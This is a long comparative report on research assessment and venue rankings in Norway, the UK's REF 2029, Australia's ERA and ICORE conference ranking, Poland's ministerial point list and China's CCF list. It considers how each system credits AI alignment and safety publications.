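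Norway also evaluates each subject nationally about once a decade. Panels of foreign experts read sample publications and grade research groups on their organisation, research quality and value to society. The Research on Research Institute's *Norway* describes this as an exercise in learning and accountability whose results do not directly affect institutions' funding.

### Whether to keep two levels

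Once universities were no longer to be paid by points, the ministry had to decide what to do with a system built to produce them. In 2023 it asked the National Board to compare three options:

1. Norway could buy its publication data from abroad, close the register and stop asking universities to report.
2. It could keep something close to the current system, with either one level of approved venues (option 2a) or two (option 2b).
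3. It could add to the current system, for example by putting more information in the register or bringing citations into the indicator.

The whole board favoured the second option, and seven of its eight members wanted two levels. They argued that level 2 encourages quality over quantity and helps researchers judge where to publish. They also wanted clearer criteria, less frequent changes, and an increase in level 2's share from 20 to 25 per cent, which would leave room for more good venues, especially in small fields. The dissenter, Jakob Maliks, thought the important job was to keep bad venues out of level 1. Maliks also believed that a single level would strengthen research published in Norwegian by putting Norwegian and international journals on an equal footing.

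The board had little reason to drop level 2 to save staff time. Producing the data and statistics took about 170 full-time staff a year, but the panels and boards that do the rating accounted for only about 1 per cent of this, according to the University of Bergen's memo *Kvalitet i vitenskapelig publisering* (2024). Staff who check publication records at each institution accounted for 72 per cent, and researchers for 21 per cent. The board thought simpler procedures could cut the institutions' reporting work by up to 30 per cent.

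The institutes clearly supported two levels, while universities and hospitals were divided. The institutes are paid by points, so their support is roughly what one would expect, but hospitals are paid by points too. Several respondents worried that universities would report less carefully once their funding no longer depended on it. This would also affect the institutes, which share many papers with universities.

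In practice, Norway has kept two levels. In November 2026, HK-dir still described how panels nominate venues for level 2. The proposed increase had not taken effect in Sikt's rules for 2025 publications, which still set the target at about 20 per cent.

### What universities do with points

The board also asked institutions how they used the indicator. Thirty-five had replied by early 2024, and all mentioned using it as management information. Twenty-six described using level 2 systematically. Ten of the 18 universities and colleges that replied used the indicator to decide promotions, research time or the distribution of local resources, as did five of 13 institute-sector respondents and one of three hospital trusts.

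The figure of ten covers three uses with very different consequences for academics, and the board did not say how many institutions relied on each. It reported that institutions rarely applied the indicator to individuals, except as a minimum requirement for research time. The examples it quoted fit this. Departments at the University of Agder considered points, among other factors, when giving individual researchers time for research. The University of South-Eastern Norway used publication records in the same way, and also in staff appraisals. Østfold University College used statistics based on the indicator to distribute research money and research time within its faculties.

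The clearest examples of points or levels affecting jobs came from institutes. The Institute for Energy Technology counted publications at levels 1 and 2 when hiring and evaluating researchers. The National Institute of Occupational Health used publication records in hiring and promotion, though it did not say that it looked at levels.

Bergen described a milder practice, and nothing in its account suggests that points decided who got a job or how much anyone taught. It had measured productivity by points per member of academic staff and quality by the level of its publications, but for large groups rather than individuals. It used these figures in its annual report to the ministry, its evaluations and its strategy. Bergen also asked the board to keep level 2 and leave academics in charge of it, so it evidently thought the ratings were useful even when no funding depended on them.

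All these answers date from before the indicator funding ended, and some of the practices probably ended with it. Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences had distributed its indicator money among its units according to the points each produced, and it no longer receives that money. But it also used points to allocate research time, as Agder did, and a university can continue doing that without the funding. At a university that does, an academic who presented alignment research only at non-archival NeurIPS workshops would earn no points for it.

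## The United Kingdom's peer review of individual papers

The United Kingdom has no venue levels or publication points, because the REF's panels grade the outputs themselves. Norway's government had a point when it called this approach too bureaucratic. The rules that the REF team published on 11 November 2026 run to about 531 pages (Roberts, 2026, *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*).

### What a four-star paper is worth

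REF 2029 covers outputs that appear between January 2021 and December 2028. Universities must submit them by noon on 24 November 2028, panels will grade them during 2029, and the results will affect funding from the academic year 2030–31, according to the overview from REF 2029 (2025). Universities sort their research into 34 subjects, including computer science, philosophy, law and economics, each with its own panel. Outputs make up 55 per cent of a department's result, case studies of the effects of research outside academia 25 per cent, and statements about strategy, people and research environment 20 per cent.

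Under REF 2029's rules on outputs (2025), a department submits 2.5 outputs for each full-time researcher, so a department with 20 researchers submits 50. A panel grades each output from unclassified to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Four stars means world-leading, and three means internationally excellent. The REF team publishes the percentage of a department's work at each grade but not the grades of individual papers.

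Each of the four UK nations has its own way of converting these percentages into funding. Research England, which funds English universities, gives four-star work four times the weight of three-star work and pays nothing for lower grades. The funding bodies could choose different weights for the REF 2029 results.

A rough value for one paper follows from these weights:

1. The REF informs the allocation of around £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026). If all of it followed the grades, outputs would account for 55 per cent, or £1.1 billion.
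2. Universities submitted more than 185,000 outputs to REF 2021, a figure that appears in REF 2029's *FAQs*. About 36 per cent got four stars and 47 per cent got three. With weights of 4 and 1, that makes about 353,000 points.
3. Each point is then worth about £3,100 a year, which is also the value of a three-star paper. A four-star paper is worth about £12,500.

This estimate is probably too high, because part of the £2 billion depends on other things, such as doctoral supervision and research income from charities. If those account for a third of the money, a four-star paper brings in about £8,300 a year. The estimate also applies English weights to the whole UK and ignores the higher rates that Research England pays for expensive subjects.

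Each exercise's results determine funding until the next exercise replaces them. The REF 2021 results will have done so for eight years. If the next results last as long, a four-star paper would earn a UK university between £65,000 and £100,000 in total, while an open NeurIPS paper from 2025 earns a Finnish university about €18,000.

However, the number of outputs is fixed, so an extra paper is worth only as much as it improves on the one it displaces. On the lower estimate, the annual gains are:

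| Grade of the new paper | Displaces a two-star paper | Displaces a three-star paper | Displaces a four-star paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stars | £8,300 | £6,200 | nothing |
| Three stars | £2,100 | nothing | a loss, so the department would not submit it |

The British system leaves academics who work on alignment much more room for informal publication than Finland's does, provided they also produce a few excellent papers. A machine-learning academic who publishes three papers a year will have 24 by the end of the eight-year period, of which the department needs two or three. The rest could be workshop papers or preprints without hurting the department's result. In Finland, each of the 24 would earn more points in a better-rated venue. A British lecturer who starts in 2027 has far less time to produce those few excellent papers.

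REF 2029 has dropped the rule that every researcher must supply at least one output. It expects departments to submit no more than five outputs per person, and a department that exceeds five must explain why. A department could therefore submit several papers by a prolific alignment researcher and none by a colleague whose project has produced nothing yet, although universities can still set their own minimum targets.

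A paper counts in full however many authors it has, and every university with an eligible author can submit it. In Norway, by contrast, a university with one of a paper's four authors gets half the points. A British university can also submit the same paper in two subjects if it belongs in both. If a philosopher and a computer scientist write a paper about what it means for a model to be honest, their university could submit it under both philosophy and computer science, and the two panels might grade it differently.

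### Neutrality between kinds of output

REF panels may not treat any form of output as inherently better or worse than another, a principle the REF team repeated when it published the final rules in November 2026. Preprints, datasets and software are all eligible, though a panel gives credit only once for material that two outputs share. Roberts reports that universities can now add a statement of up to 300 words when an output does not make its research contribution clear. This could help with safety benchmarks and software, where the research may not be obvious from the files.

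Universities can also submit confidential reports written for companies or government bodies if the sponsor agrees. An academic who tests an unreleased model for its developer and cannot publish the findings could still earn credit for the work, whereas a formula that counts publications would give none.

Books earn less credit than under Finland's fourfold weighting. A British university can ask for a long work to count as two outputs, but the panels rejected triple and quadruple weighting. A double-weighted four-star book on alignment would therefore add as much to the university's result as two four-star papers.

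Different kinds of output can still get different average grades under this principle. A four-page workshop paper has little room for the experiments that would show rigour, and a panel that marks it down for missing experiments is judging its content. A full conference paper has more space and has usually been revised in response to reviewers. Workshop papers could therefore score lower even with a neutral panel.

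### What computer science panellists can see

The REF 2021 rules barred panels from using journal impact factors, journal rankings or a publisher's reputation to judge quality. Panellists still know where a paper appeared. In *Output Evaluation*, Alan Dix, who served on the REF 2014 computer science panel, writes that its working spreadsheets showed each output's title, venue, type, length, date, associated staff member and citations in Scopus, a commercial database. Dix also writes that other panels gave "far greater emphasis" to panellists' expertise. Someone grading a paper from an unfamiliar subfield has more reason to rely on the venue and citation count, whatever the rules are.

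According to REF 2014's *Sub-panel 11*, the computer science panel intended to use Google Scholar as well as Scopus for citation data, but the organisers could not agree with Google on a way to get the figures in bulk. Google Scholar covers conference papers and preprints more fully than the commercial databases do, so its absence probably hurt subjects that publish mainly at conferences. Panellists did have tables showing how many citations a paper of a given area and age needed to be in the top 1, 5, 10 or 25 per cent. These at least kept them from comparing the citation counts of new papers with those of old ones.

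REF 2021 continued to use citation data, and its citation data user group included a member of the computer science panel. Roberts reports that the science and engineering panels, which include computer science, will use citation data for REF 2029, though differently from the medical panels. Only one social science panel and no arts and humanities panel will use it. The computer scientists might therefore see a citation count for the honesty paper in the example above when the philosophers do not.

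The 2014 results also suggest that a paper's topic can affect its grade. In a later analysis, Dix found that the panel gave top grades to theoretical work more often than to applied and human-centred work with a similar citation standing. This could be bias, or citations could be a poor measure of quality across these subjects. Alignment includes both kinds of work, from proofs about learning algorithms to studies of how people respond to a model's advice. If the pattern persists, it would favour theoretical alignment work over applied and human-centred work, without necessarily lowering grades for the field as a whole.

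IET's *Use of taxonomy* shows that the REF 2021 computer science panel defined its scope with a 2012 classification from the Association for Computing Machinery. The classification predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by four years, so alignment papers are likely to fall under broader headings such as machine learning. REF 2029's *Panel criteria and working methods* includes classifications for matching outputs to assessors. A good match would make an alignment paper more likely to reach an assessor who can judge it without looking at the venue.

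Outsiders can't easily tell whether conference papers get lower grades than journal articles, because the REF team publishes lists of submitted outputs but not their individual grades. They can compare departments that submitted many conference papers with departments that submitted few, but those departments also differ in size, funding and subject. Most of the outputs that computer science departments submitted to REF 2021 were journal articles, even though the field's leading venues are conferences. Possible reasons include distrust of conferences, some subfields' preference for journals, and the years that authors often have to turn a conference paper into a longer article before the deadline.

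### How departments choose

Panels read only the papers that departments choose to submit. A department with 20 researchers might have several hundred eligible outputs and need to submit 50. It typically asks colleagues, and sometimes outside academics, to predict what grade each output would get. Because the panel's grades for individual outputs stay secret, these readers can see whether the department as a whole did better or worse than they expected, but not which of their predictions were right.

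In these conditions, committees are tempted to treat a venue's name as evidence of a paper's quality. The name is easy to check, and a committee can defend a decision based on it to a disappointed colleague. It is also informative, because NeurIPS reviewers have at least examined a NeurIPS paper, whereas a department with one alignment researcher may have nobody else who can assess a preprint on the subject.

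The best-known British example of a venue ranking entering a system that formally has none comes from business schools. John Mingers and Hugh Willmott argued in 2013 that these schools had let one journal list, from the Association of Business Schools, define good research. REF panels did not officially use such lists, but managers could use them to guess what panels would like. Mingers and Willmott were critics of the list and wrote about a discipline that publishes mainly in journals. Their example does not show how many computer science departments have adopted a venue ranking.

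The rules do little to prevent this. Every university must have a code of practice with fair and transparent procedures for choosing outputs, and staff can complain if the university breaks it. The REF team requires the code to cover employment links, the allocation of outputs to subjects, and how well the submission represents the department's research, but not the treatment of venues. The funding bodies say in their answers about open access that they don't seek to limit where authors publish, but this doesn't stop a head of department from doing so.

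Each department must now explain how its outputs reflect the range of its research, and give a reason if it leaves an area out. This requirement could help alignment researchers, because a department that advertises an alignment group but submits none of the group's papers would have to explain why. An acceptable reason is that the group is new and has not yet produced any outputs. The panels do not grade the department's explanation separately, but they will consider it when they assess the department's strategy and environment.

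The funding formula also helps to explain the moves to teaching-only contracts before REF 2021. If a full-time lecturer's best work would get two stars, the outputs bring in no money but lower the department's published average. Moving the lecturer to a teaching-only contract reduces the number of outputs the department needs by 2.5 and improves its percentages. The department loses some income, because the payments for case studies and research environment also depend on the number of research staff. For REF 2029, the funding bodies will use an average of staff numbers instead of a count on a single date, which makes a last-minute contract change less useful.

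The main risk for an alignment academic is that their department will predict too low a score for their work. If a committee expects two stars for a preprint that a panel would have given four, the university loses money without knowing it, and the author gets a reputation for weak research. Getting two or three papers into a leading conference can reduce this risk.

### Who owns a paper when its author moves

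In REF 2029, a university cannot claim most papers that researchers worked on before they arrived, which matters for alignment because many people enter the field from companies or non-profits. It may submit an output only if someone who contributed significantly to it worked at the university when the output first became public, or during the research that led to it. In the second case, the employment must fall within the two years before the output appeared. The job must be at least a fifth of full-time, last at least 12 months without a break, and explicitly include research.

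| Situation | Can the university submit the output? |
|---|---|
| It appears while an author has an eligible job there | Yes |
| It appears 18 months after the author leaves, from research done in that job | Yes, unless the university made the author compulsorily redundant |
| It appeared before the author arrived | No, except for books and some other long projects |
| The author has only a visiting or honorary post | No |
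| A doctoral student is the sole author | No |
| A doctoral student and an eligible supervisor both made significant contributions | Yes |

The REF team wants universities to hire people for their future work, and to stop recruiting them shortly before the deadline to gain their finished papers. If a researcher leaves an AI company with five excellent papers, the university that hires them cannot submit any of those papers. The same is usually true of a candidate from another university, so the rule does not favour academics over people from industry. A philosopher with a recent book has an advantage over both, because a new employer can claim a long-form work for up to five years after publication.

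Universities also keep some credit for the work of researchers who leave. If an academic leaves for an AI company in 2026, the university can submit papers from research done before the move that appear as late as 2028. Part-time posts can also establish a link. A non-profit researcher who works at a university one day a week for a year could meet the employment test, but an honorary title would not be enough.

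The rules on students could exclude some alignment work. A university cannot submit a paper if its only link to the paper is a doctoral student, even when the student has co-authors elsewhere. It therefore gets no credit for a paper that a student writes with a mentor at a non-profit, without a significant contribution from a university supervisor.

Preprints make it harder to settle which date counts as publication. A researcher might post a preprint in May 2027, move from a company to a university on 1 September, and have the paper published in the NeurIPS proceedings in December. If the preprint sets the date, the university cannot submit the paper, because it was public before the job began. If the proceedings set the date, the university can submit it as long as the job lasts 12 months, even though the company paid for all the research.

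The ordinary meaning of "first made publicly available" and the REF team's stated aim of crediting universities only for research they enabled both suggest that the preprint's date counts. Other provisions suggest that the date of the final version counts. Universities may enter papers that a publisher has accepted but that are not yet public, which would include almost no machine learning papers if preprints counted as public. A provision about delays during the pandemic also refers to the "final form" of an output. And in REF 2021, universities could submit the final version of a paper whose preprint dated from the previous assessment period, provided they had not already submitted the preprint. A cautious university would use the preprint's date when the author has just arrived from a company.

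A preprint's earlier date can help the university when an academic leaves for a company. If the academic leaves at the end of August 2026, a preprint from June 2028 falls within the two-year limit, but a proceedings paper from December 2028 does not.

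## Australia's national assessment and the CORE conference ranking

Australia has had two systems that gave letter grades to computer science conferences, and people often confuse them. One was part of Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), the national government's research assessment, which dropped its grades in 2011 and held its last round in 2018. The other is the CORE ranking, which Australasian computing academics started and now run with colleagues in Italy and Spain. CORE's grades are the ones researchers still worry about, although the government has no part in CORE.

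### What happened to ERA

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal funding agency, ran ERA in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018. Its committees rated each field at each university from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning world standard. Universities had to submit all their eligible outputs, so they could not select only their best, as British departments do.

For the 2010 round, the ARC also graded journals and conferences. The website *Search Official Conference Rankings (2026)* still lists ERA's conference grades alongside CORE's current ones, and the two can differ widely. For example, the ACM's conference on electronic commerce has a B in the ERA list but an A* in the CORE list, where it appears under its newer name, Economics and Computation. A researcher who looks up a conference there has to check which list the grade comes from.

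In May 2011 the research minister, Kim Carr, abolished the grades because research managers were misusing them, for example by setting targets for papers in A and A* journals. Finland's Publication Forum gave a similar reason for abolishing level 3. In ERA's later rounds, the ARC used citation analysis for most sciences but peer review for computing. Reviewers read a sample of each university's computing papers, without official grades for the venues.

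The education minister, Jason Clare, cancelled the next ERA round in August 2022, while the ARC was preparing it. He wanted "a modern, data-driven approach informed by expert review" instead, according to Research Professional News' *Jason Clare launches Australian Research Council review*. Ksenia Sawczak, a commentator on Australian research policy, calls ERA cumbersome and outdated and says universities applauded the decision. Margaret Sheil, who reviewed the law governing the ARC in 2023, compared the old system to taking a Ferrari to buy milk and bread, as reported in Future Campus' *Rankings still rated unacceptable by ARC*.

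The planned replacement is called the Research Insights Capability. In its consultation draft, the Australian Research Council (2025) proposed data dashboards, in-depth studies and annual reports on the state of research, and promised not to "rank, score or rate institutions". The Regional Universities Network (2025) objected that the draft seemed to include no objective measure of research quality.

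In Future Campus' *Everyone Gets A Ribbon*, a Curtin University researcher said the Australian Research Council (ARC) would not base the system on the commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus. The likely alternative is OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. Some respondents quoted in the ARC's *Informing Research Insights Capability* warned that OpenAlex contains attribution errors and may include predatory journals. Machine learning could be especially prone to attribution errors because one project often appears in several versions.

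In *Statement of Expectations March 2026*, Clare (2026) asked the Australian Research Council (ARC) for options for a new national research assessment system. The ARC's chair, Peter Shergold, replied in the council's *Statement of Intent August 2026* (2026) that a proposal should be ready in the fourth quarter of the year. The ARC's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026) still lists the system as something to develop. Australia therefore had no national research assessment in operation at the start of December 2026.

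Publications also do not affect the block grants that universities receive for research. The federal government stopped counting them in 2017 and now divides the money according to research income and the number of students who complete research degrees. An extra NeurIPS or workshop paper therefore earns an Australian university nothing directly. But a good publication record helps an academic win grants, which raise the university's block grant in later years. Income from companies and charities counts too, so when an outside funder pays for alignment research, that money also raises the university's later block grants.

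### How a conference gets its grade

CORE is the Computing Research and Education Association of Australasia. In December 2023 it agreed to share its conference ranking with one Spanish and two Italian computing societies, according to GII-GRIN-SCIE, a website for those societies' own conference rating. The joint version, called ICORE, covers only conferences because CORE stopped ranking journals in 2022 for lack of resources.

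ICORE invites applications about every three years. For the latest edition, ICORE2026, it accepted them between 1 May and 12 June 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Any suitably qualified academic can apply on a conference's behalf, which typically takes a couple of days' work. To enter the ranking or move up it, a conference must meet several conditions, which ICORE sets out in its rules:

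- It must have met at least three times and published at least ten full papers each time.
- Its reviewers must read full papers, not just abstracts.
- Its papers from at least the past five years must be in Scopus and in DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

A conference less than five years old may get the label "new" instead of a grade.

A committee of academics for each area of computing then decides. The committee considers citations, acceptance rates, and the standing of the people who organise the conference and publish there. It has no fixed formula for combining these.

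In 2021, for example, the committee ruled on a request from CSL, a logic conference, to move from B to A. It compared CSL's citations with those of papers from A and A* conferences in theoretical computer science. CORE reported that only 3.13 per cent of CSL's papers reached the top quarter of that group, and 31.25 per cent the top half. A typical conference in the group would have had 25 and 50 per cent. CSL's percentages match one and ten papers out of 32. If the sample was that small, a few more well-cited papers would have changed the result considerably.

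The committee also looked at h-indices, which work like the h5-index but cover a researcher's whole career. The median was 16 for CSL's programme committee, the academics who choose its papers. CORE counted 32 of the programme committee's 75 members as established researchers. Twelve of those 32 had published at CSL, but only four had done so in more than one year. CORE's committee turned down the request.

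This last check is meant to show whether a field's leading researchers support the conference. In one 2023 submission, only one of nine listed researchers had published at the venue in the previous five years or so. The check is harder to manipulate than an acceptance rate, which organisers can lower by attracting weak papers. However, it favours conferences that already have famous authors.

ICORE also reviews some conferences whether or not they apply, including 34 in the 2026 round. Six of these did not send a submission. ICORE cut four of the six from A to B "based on limited data", and the other two kept their A. A conference can thus lose its grade partly because nobody spent the two days needed to assemble the evidence.

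### Where safety work stands in ICORE2026

The grades below come from the copy on *Search Official Conference Rankings (2026)*, and the definitions from CORE.

| Grade | Meaning | Conferences that might publish AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Flagship of its area | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, ACL, EMNLP |
| A | Excellent | AISTATS, UAI (uncertainty in AI), AAMAS (multi-agent systems), ECAI, NAACL |
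| B | Good to very good | SAFECOMP (safety of computer systems), TARK (rationality and knowledge) |
| C | Meets basic standards of peer review | AIES (AI, ethics and society), ICAIL (AI and law) |
| Unranked | No decision made | CoRL (robot learning) |
| Not listed | | FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning), COLM (language modelling) |

ICLR and EMNLP, which Finland kept at level 1, are both A* in the CORE ranking, and one of the Finnish proposals to promote ICLR cited that grade. Technical alignment research does very well because all three big machine-learning conferences are A*. Computer vision has no advantage over it, since the leading vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, have the same grade.

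Research on the ethics and governance of AI does much worse. AIES, one of its two main conferences, is ranked C, the same as the Asian Conference on Machine Learning. FAccT, the other, is missing, although it has met since 2018 and is old enough to be ranked. Either nobody applied for it to be included or the committee turned it down, and ICORE does not notify applicants individually when it leaves out a new conference. SaTML and COLM are also missing because they first met in 2023 and 2024 and do not yet have the five years of papers that ICORE wants, although it could have labelled them "new".

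Authors whose work fits SaTML have good alternatives. A paper on how to attack a language model could go to USENIX Security or the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, both ranked A*. A paper on how regulators should audit AI companies is harder to place. Its author could try a law or policy journal, but ICORE doesn't grade those, so a computing department that relies on the ranking would have to judge the journal some other way.

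ICORE grades apply only to full papers in a conference's main track, so a workshop paper or short paper at NeurIPS does not get the A*. Read strictly, the rule also excludes NeurIPS's separate datasets and benchmarks track, where researchers publish many tests of model safety. A promotion committee would probably see "NeurIPS" on the CV and count the paper anyway, but a stricter committee could cite ICORE's rules to exclude it.

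### How an unofficial ranking affects money and jobs

A head of department may have to choose between travel requests from a cryptographer, a roboticist and an alignment researcher without knowing any of their conferences well. ICORE offers a free way to compare conferences across most of computing, and its rankings come from academics rather than managers. Promotion panels and grant reviewers from other disciplines have the same difficulty, and an A* is easier to explain to them than ICLR's reputation.

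Travel funding matters especially in computing because conferences such as NeurIPS expect someone to present each paper in person. If a department pays only for trips to A and A* conferences, its staff may not be able to publish at a B conference.

CORE's own prizes show how readily academics use venues as evidence of quality. When its president, Rachel Cardell-Oliver (2025), announced an award for a doctoral thesis, the citation included the fact that the research had appeared in "prestigious publication venues including NeurIPS, WWW, ICDM and ICLR". All four are ranked A* in ICORE2026. The judges mentioned these venues although they did not need to, since they also had reports from two expert examiners.

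In *Core Rankings 2026*, a discussion on the forum for the proof-checking program Lean, Shreyas Srinivas (2026) wrote that the rankings affect young researchers' careers, grant applications, and travel money from universities. Marcin Pilipczuk, a theoretical computer scientist, replied that in Poland the grades convert directly into points in the evaluation of institutions, and therefore into funding. Other national lists also use CORE grades.

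These accounts come from people whose conferences had just been downgraded, and none includes a figure for lost money or a specific job that someone missed out on. They are good evidence that researchers expect the grades to matter, but the discussion does not show how many Australian departments have written ICORE into their promotion or travel rules.

Nicolai Kraus, another participant, found the practice inconsistent. Many universities have signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which Kraus took to forbid judging researchers by citations and h-indices, yet they use a ranking based on those numbers. Srinivas called this "indirection", since the university looks only at the grade and leaves the h-indices to CORE. DORA's main recommendation is narrower than Kraus suggested. It is that institutions should not use journal-based metrics as a substitute for judging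 individual papers and people. A conference grade is not a journal metric, but a university that hires by it still breaks with the spirit of the recommendation. Kraus's suggestion that staff raise DORA with their managers seems reasonable.

### ITP's fall from A to B

The discussion started with the downgrade of ITP, the conference on interactive theorem proving, a field in which people write proofs with software such as Lean, which checks every step. According to *16th International Conference on Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025), ITP covers theory, software and applications, including program verification, security and the formalisation of mathematics. ITP and its predecessors have met since 1988.

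ICORE2026 moved ITP from A to B. It also graded CPP, a conference on certified programs and proofs, for the first time, giving it a B. Srinivas described these as the only two conferences devoted specifically to formalisation, so the field no longer had a specialist conference above B. Srinivas added that in algorithms research, a B typically means a conference that accepts extremely incremental papers, which hiring committees ignore.

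Assia Mahboubi, who works on theorem proving, posted the committee's explanation and concluded that the ranking depended on the h-indices of the authors and the programme committee, regardless of what people thought of the papers. The committee had noticed that even the field's top researchers had lower h-indices than their counterparts in other areas of theory, and attributed this to the field being "somewhat closed". Srinivas called that extremely false, because people come to ITP from programming languages, verification and mathematics. Another participant pointed out that the mathematicians lowered the field's h-indices further, since theirs tend to be very low.

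The best argument against the downgrade is that h-indices depend partly on field size. If a small field and a large one produce equally good work, the leading researchers in the small field will usually have lower h-indices, because fewer people are writing papers that might cite them. The committee noticed the difference and offered an explanation for it, but still seems to have counted it against ITP. It could have compared ITP's authors with researchers in fields of similar size, or asked outside experts to read a sample of papers.

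Srinivas also objected to the committee's membership. ICORE puts ITP under theory of computation, along with algorithms. Srinivas counted three algorithms and complexity researchers among the committee's six members, and Pilipczuk classed four of the six under algorithmic and structural graph theory. In Srinivas's list of the committee's changes, at least seven conferences on logic, verification and theorem proving fell from A to B and none rose. Two algorithms conferences rose from A to A*, and two minor ones fell to B.

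The pattern may reflect a biased committee, but a fair one could produce much the same result by applying a single citation standard to all of theory, if logicians cite each other less than algorithms researchers do. Srinivas seemed to lean towards the second explanation, complaining of uniform thresholds set without much input from the communities concerned, and said the list was not meant to insinuate anything. Broader committee membership might help in either case, because a logician could explain why the numbers are low.

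ICORE's method still has merits. Every research community thinks its own conferences are excellent, so a ranking based on each community's opinion would contain very few Bs. Citations and h-indices at least give the committee something to compare. Some logic and verification conferences also rank highly. CAV and LICS, two leading conferences in these subjects, have an A*, and CADE and IJCAR, two conferences on automated reasoning, have an A. ICORE also publishes its reasons, so Mahboubi could quote the remark about a closed field and Srinivas could dispute it, whereas Finland's computing panel recorded no reason for treating EMNLP and NAACL differently.

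Researchers who publish at ITP could respond to the downgrade by sending their best work to CAV or IJCAR. Srinivas doubted that CAV was a real substitute, since theorem proving is not its main subject. If authors moved, ITP would lose some of its most-cited papers and best-known names, which would make an A harder to regain in the next round, around 2029. The downgrade would then have helped cause the weakness it was supposed to measure. It is too early to tell whether this is happening.

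Alignment researchers mostly avoid this problem by publishing at the big machine-learning conferences, which would be rated A* without them. They would face it if they founded their own conference, which would have to wait about five years for a grade and would have many young authors with low h-indices. Even if the papers were excellent, an Australian lecturer whose department funds travel according to a conference's grade would have good reason to keep submitting to NeurIPS.

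## Point lists, national rankings and local decisions in other countries

The Polish science ministry converts ICORE's grades into points by regulation, while universities in Australia, where the ranking began, can ignore them.

### Poland's list of points

The ministry keeps a list of journals and conferences, each worth between 20 and 200 points, and a paper earns the points of its venue. NeurIPS had the maximum of 200 every year from 2017 to 2024, according to the page *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* in MOST Wiedzy, an online research catalogue.

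The minister rewrote the rules for the list in the spring of 2026. Under Minister Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego's *Rozporządzenie Ministra Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego z dnia 30 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026), a conference must appear in both ICORE and the DBLP bibliography, and its ICORE grade determines its points. Most journals get theirs from their position in citation rankings:

| Points | Conference's ICORE grade | Journal's percentile |
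|---|---|---|
| 200 | A* | 93 or higher |
| 140 | A | 75 to below 93 |
| 100 | – | 50 to below 75 |
| 70 | B | 25 to below 50 |
| 40 | C | below 25 |
| 20 | Australasian or regional | – |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are all ranked A*, so a paper at any of them earns as many points as one in roughly the top 7 per cent of journals. AIES and FAccT are the main conferences on the ethics and governance of AI, but an AIES paper earns only 40 points, and a FAccT paper earns none because ICORE does not list the conference. A paper in a journal just above the middle of its field earns 100, so researchers in this area who need points would do better to publish there than at either conference.

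ITP's fall from A to B would halve the value of each paper from 140 points to 70. However, the Science Evaluation Commission, which drafts the list, can move a conference up or down by as many as two steps if it thinks ICORE's grade misrepresents the conference's standing, but it must publish its reasons. Polish researchers in theorem proving can therefore make their case to the Commission as well as to ICORE. They have a little time to do so, because the old list applies to 2026 and the new one starts in 2027, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Wiceministra nauki zapowiada koniec punktowej oceny uczelni i wyższe nakłady na naukę* (2026).

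The ministry's memorandum on the new rules, Minister Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego's *Uzasadnienie*, calls the lists important instruments of state science policy because they shape academics' publishing habits. It also objects that badly scored journals had drawn papers away from better-established ones.

### From points to a discipline's grade

The commission grades each discipline at each university, such as computer science at Gdańsk. Gdańsk University of Technology's *Evaluation of the quality of scientific activities in 2026* explains that a discipline needed at least 12 full-time researchers to enter the evaluation for 2022–2025 and received one of five grades from A+ to C. The university submits its best publications, up to about three per researcher, and the commission compares its average points per researcher with other universities' averages. Research income and effects on society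 count separately.

A department with 20 researchers could enter about 60 papers. If it replaced a 40-point paper with one from NeurIPS, its total would rise by 160 points, or 8 per researcher. Papers beyond the limit add no points, so, as in Britain, a productive academic can release some work as preprints without hurting the department's result.

The grade affects how much money the university receives and whether it may award doctorates in the subject. A department just below the grade it needs for doctorates has far more reason to care about one paper than one in the middle of a grade. The ministry released the latest results in July 2026. The commission's chair expected many appeals, with final grades by the end of November, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Szef KEN* (2026).

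Officials themselves think points have too much influence on individual careers. Karolina Zioło-Pużuk, a deputy science minister, blames the system for paper mills and for universities that push researchers into teaching posts. Nauka w Polsce's *Prof. Pałys dla PAP* (2026) reports that Marcin Pałys, who chairs the national science council, has urged people not to give points too much weight, above all when judging a single researcher.

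In response, a draft law from June 2026 would forbid universities to base the research part of an academic's regular appraisal solely on achievements counted in the national evaluation, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Do 13 lipca można zgłaszać opinie do projektu noweli ustawy* (2026). Because of the word "solely", a university could comply by adding one minor criterion and changing little else. The draft would also lengthen the evaluation period from four years to five and have experts judge each university as a place to work, but it would keep the existing criteria for disciplines. The first evaluation under the new law is due in 2031. A NeurIPS paper will still earn 200 points under the new regulation, despite the headline of Nauka w Polsce's *Zioło-Pużuk* (2026) about an end to the chase for points.

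Polish computer scientists had feared they would lose those points. In February, after proposals to score conferences lower, the computing committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences (Komitet Informatyki PAN, 2026) argued that A* and A conferences are equivalent to journals in the top quarter. It said a cut would discriminate against computing and distort the incentives of young researchers, who build their careers on conference papers.

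Some of the committee's evidence is out of date. The committee puts ICML's acceptance rate at 20–25 per cent, but ICML accepted 27 or 28 per cent of submissions in each year from 2023 to 2025, according to MyHuiban's *ICML 2026*. It also cites Australia's ERA as a comparable system, although ERA dropped its conference grades in 2011. The basic complaint is still fair, because a cut would have lowered the value of the best computing papers even though their quality had not changed. The minister's regulation kept the top conferences level with the top journals.

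### China's unofficial list

China's best-known conference grades come from a professional society, the China Computer Federation (CCF), which sorts computing conferences and journals into A, B and C. The CCF calls its list a recommendation and warns against judging research by it alone, but many computing departments use the grades in their rules for doctoral graduation, hiring and promotion, sometimes with their own changes. The grades therefore put pressure on individuals, including students, directly rather than through a national formula.

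In China, ICML and NeurIPS both have an A, as MyHuiban shows. COLT, the main conference on learning theory, has a B, although ICORE ranks it A*. An alignment researcher who published a theorem about learning algorithms at COLT would earn the maximum in Poland but only a B in China.

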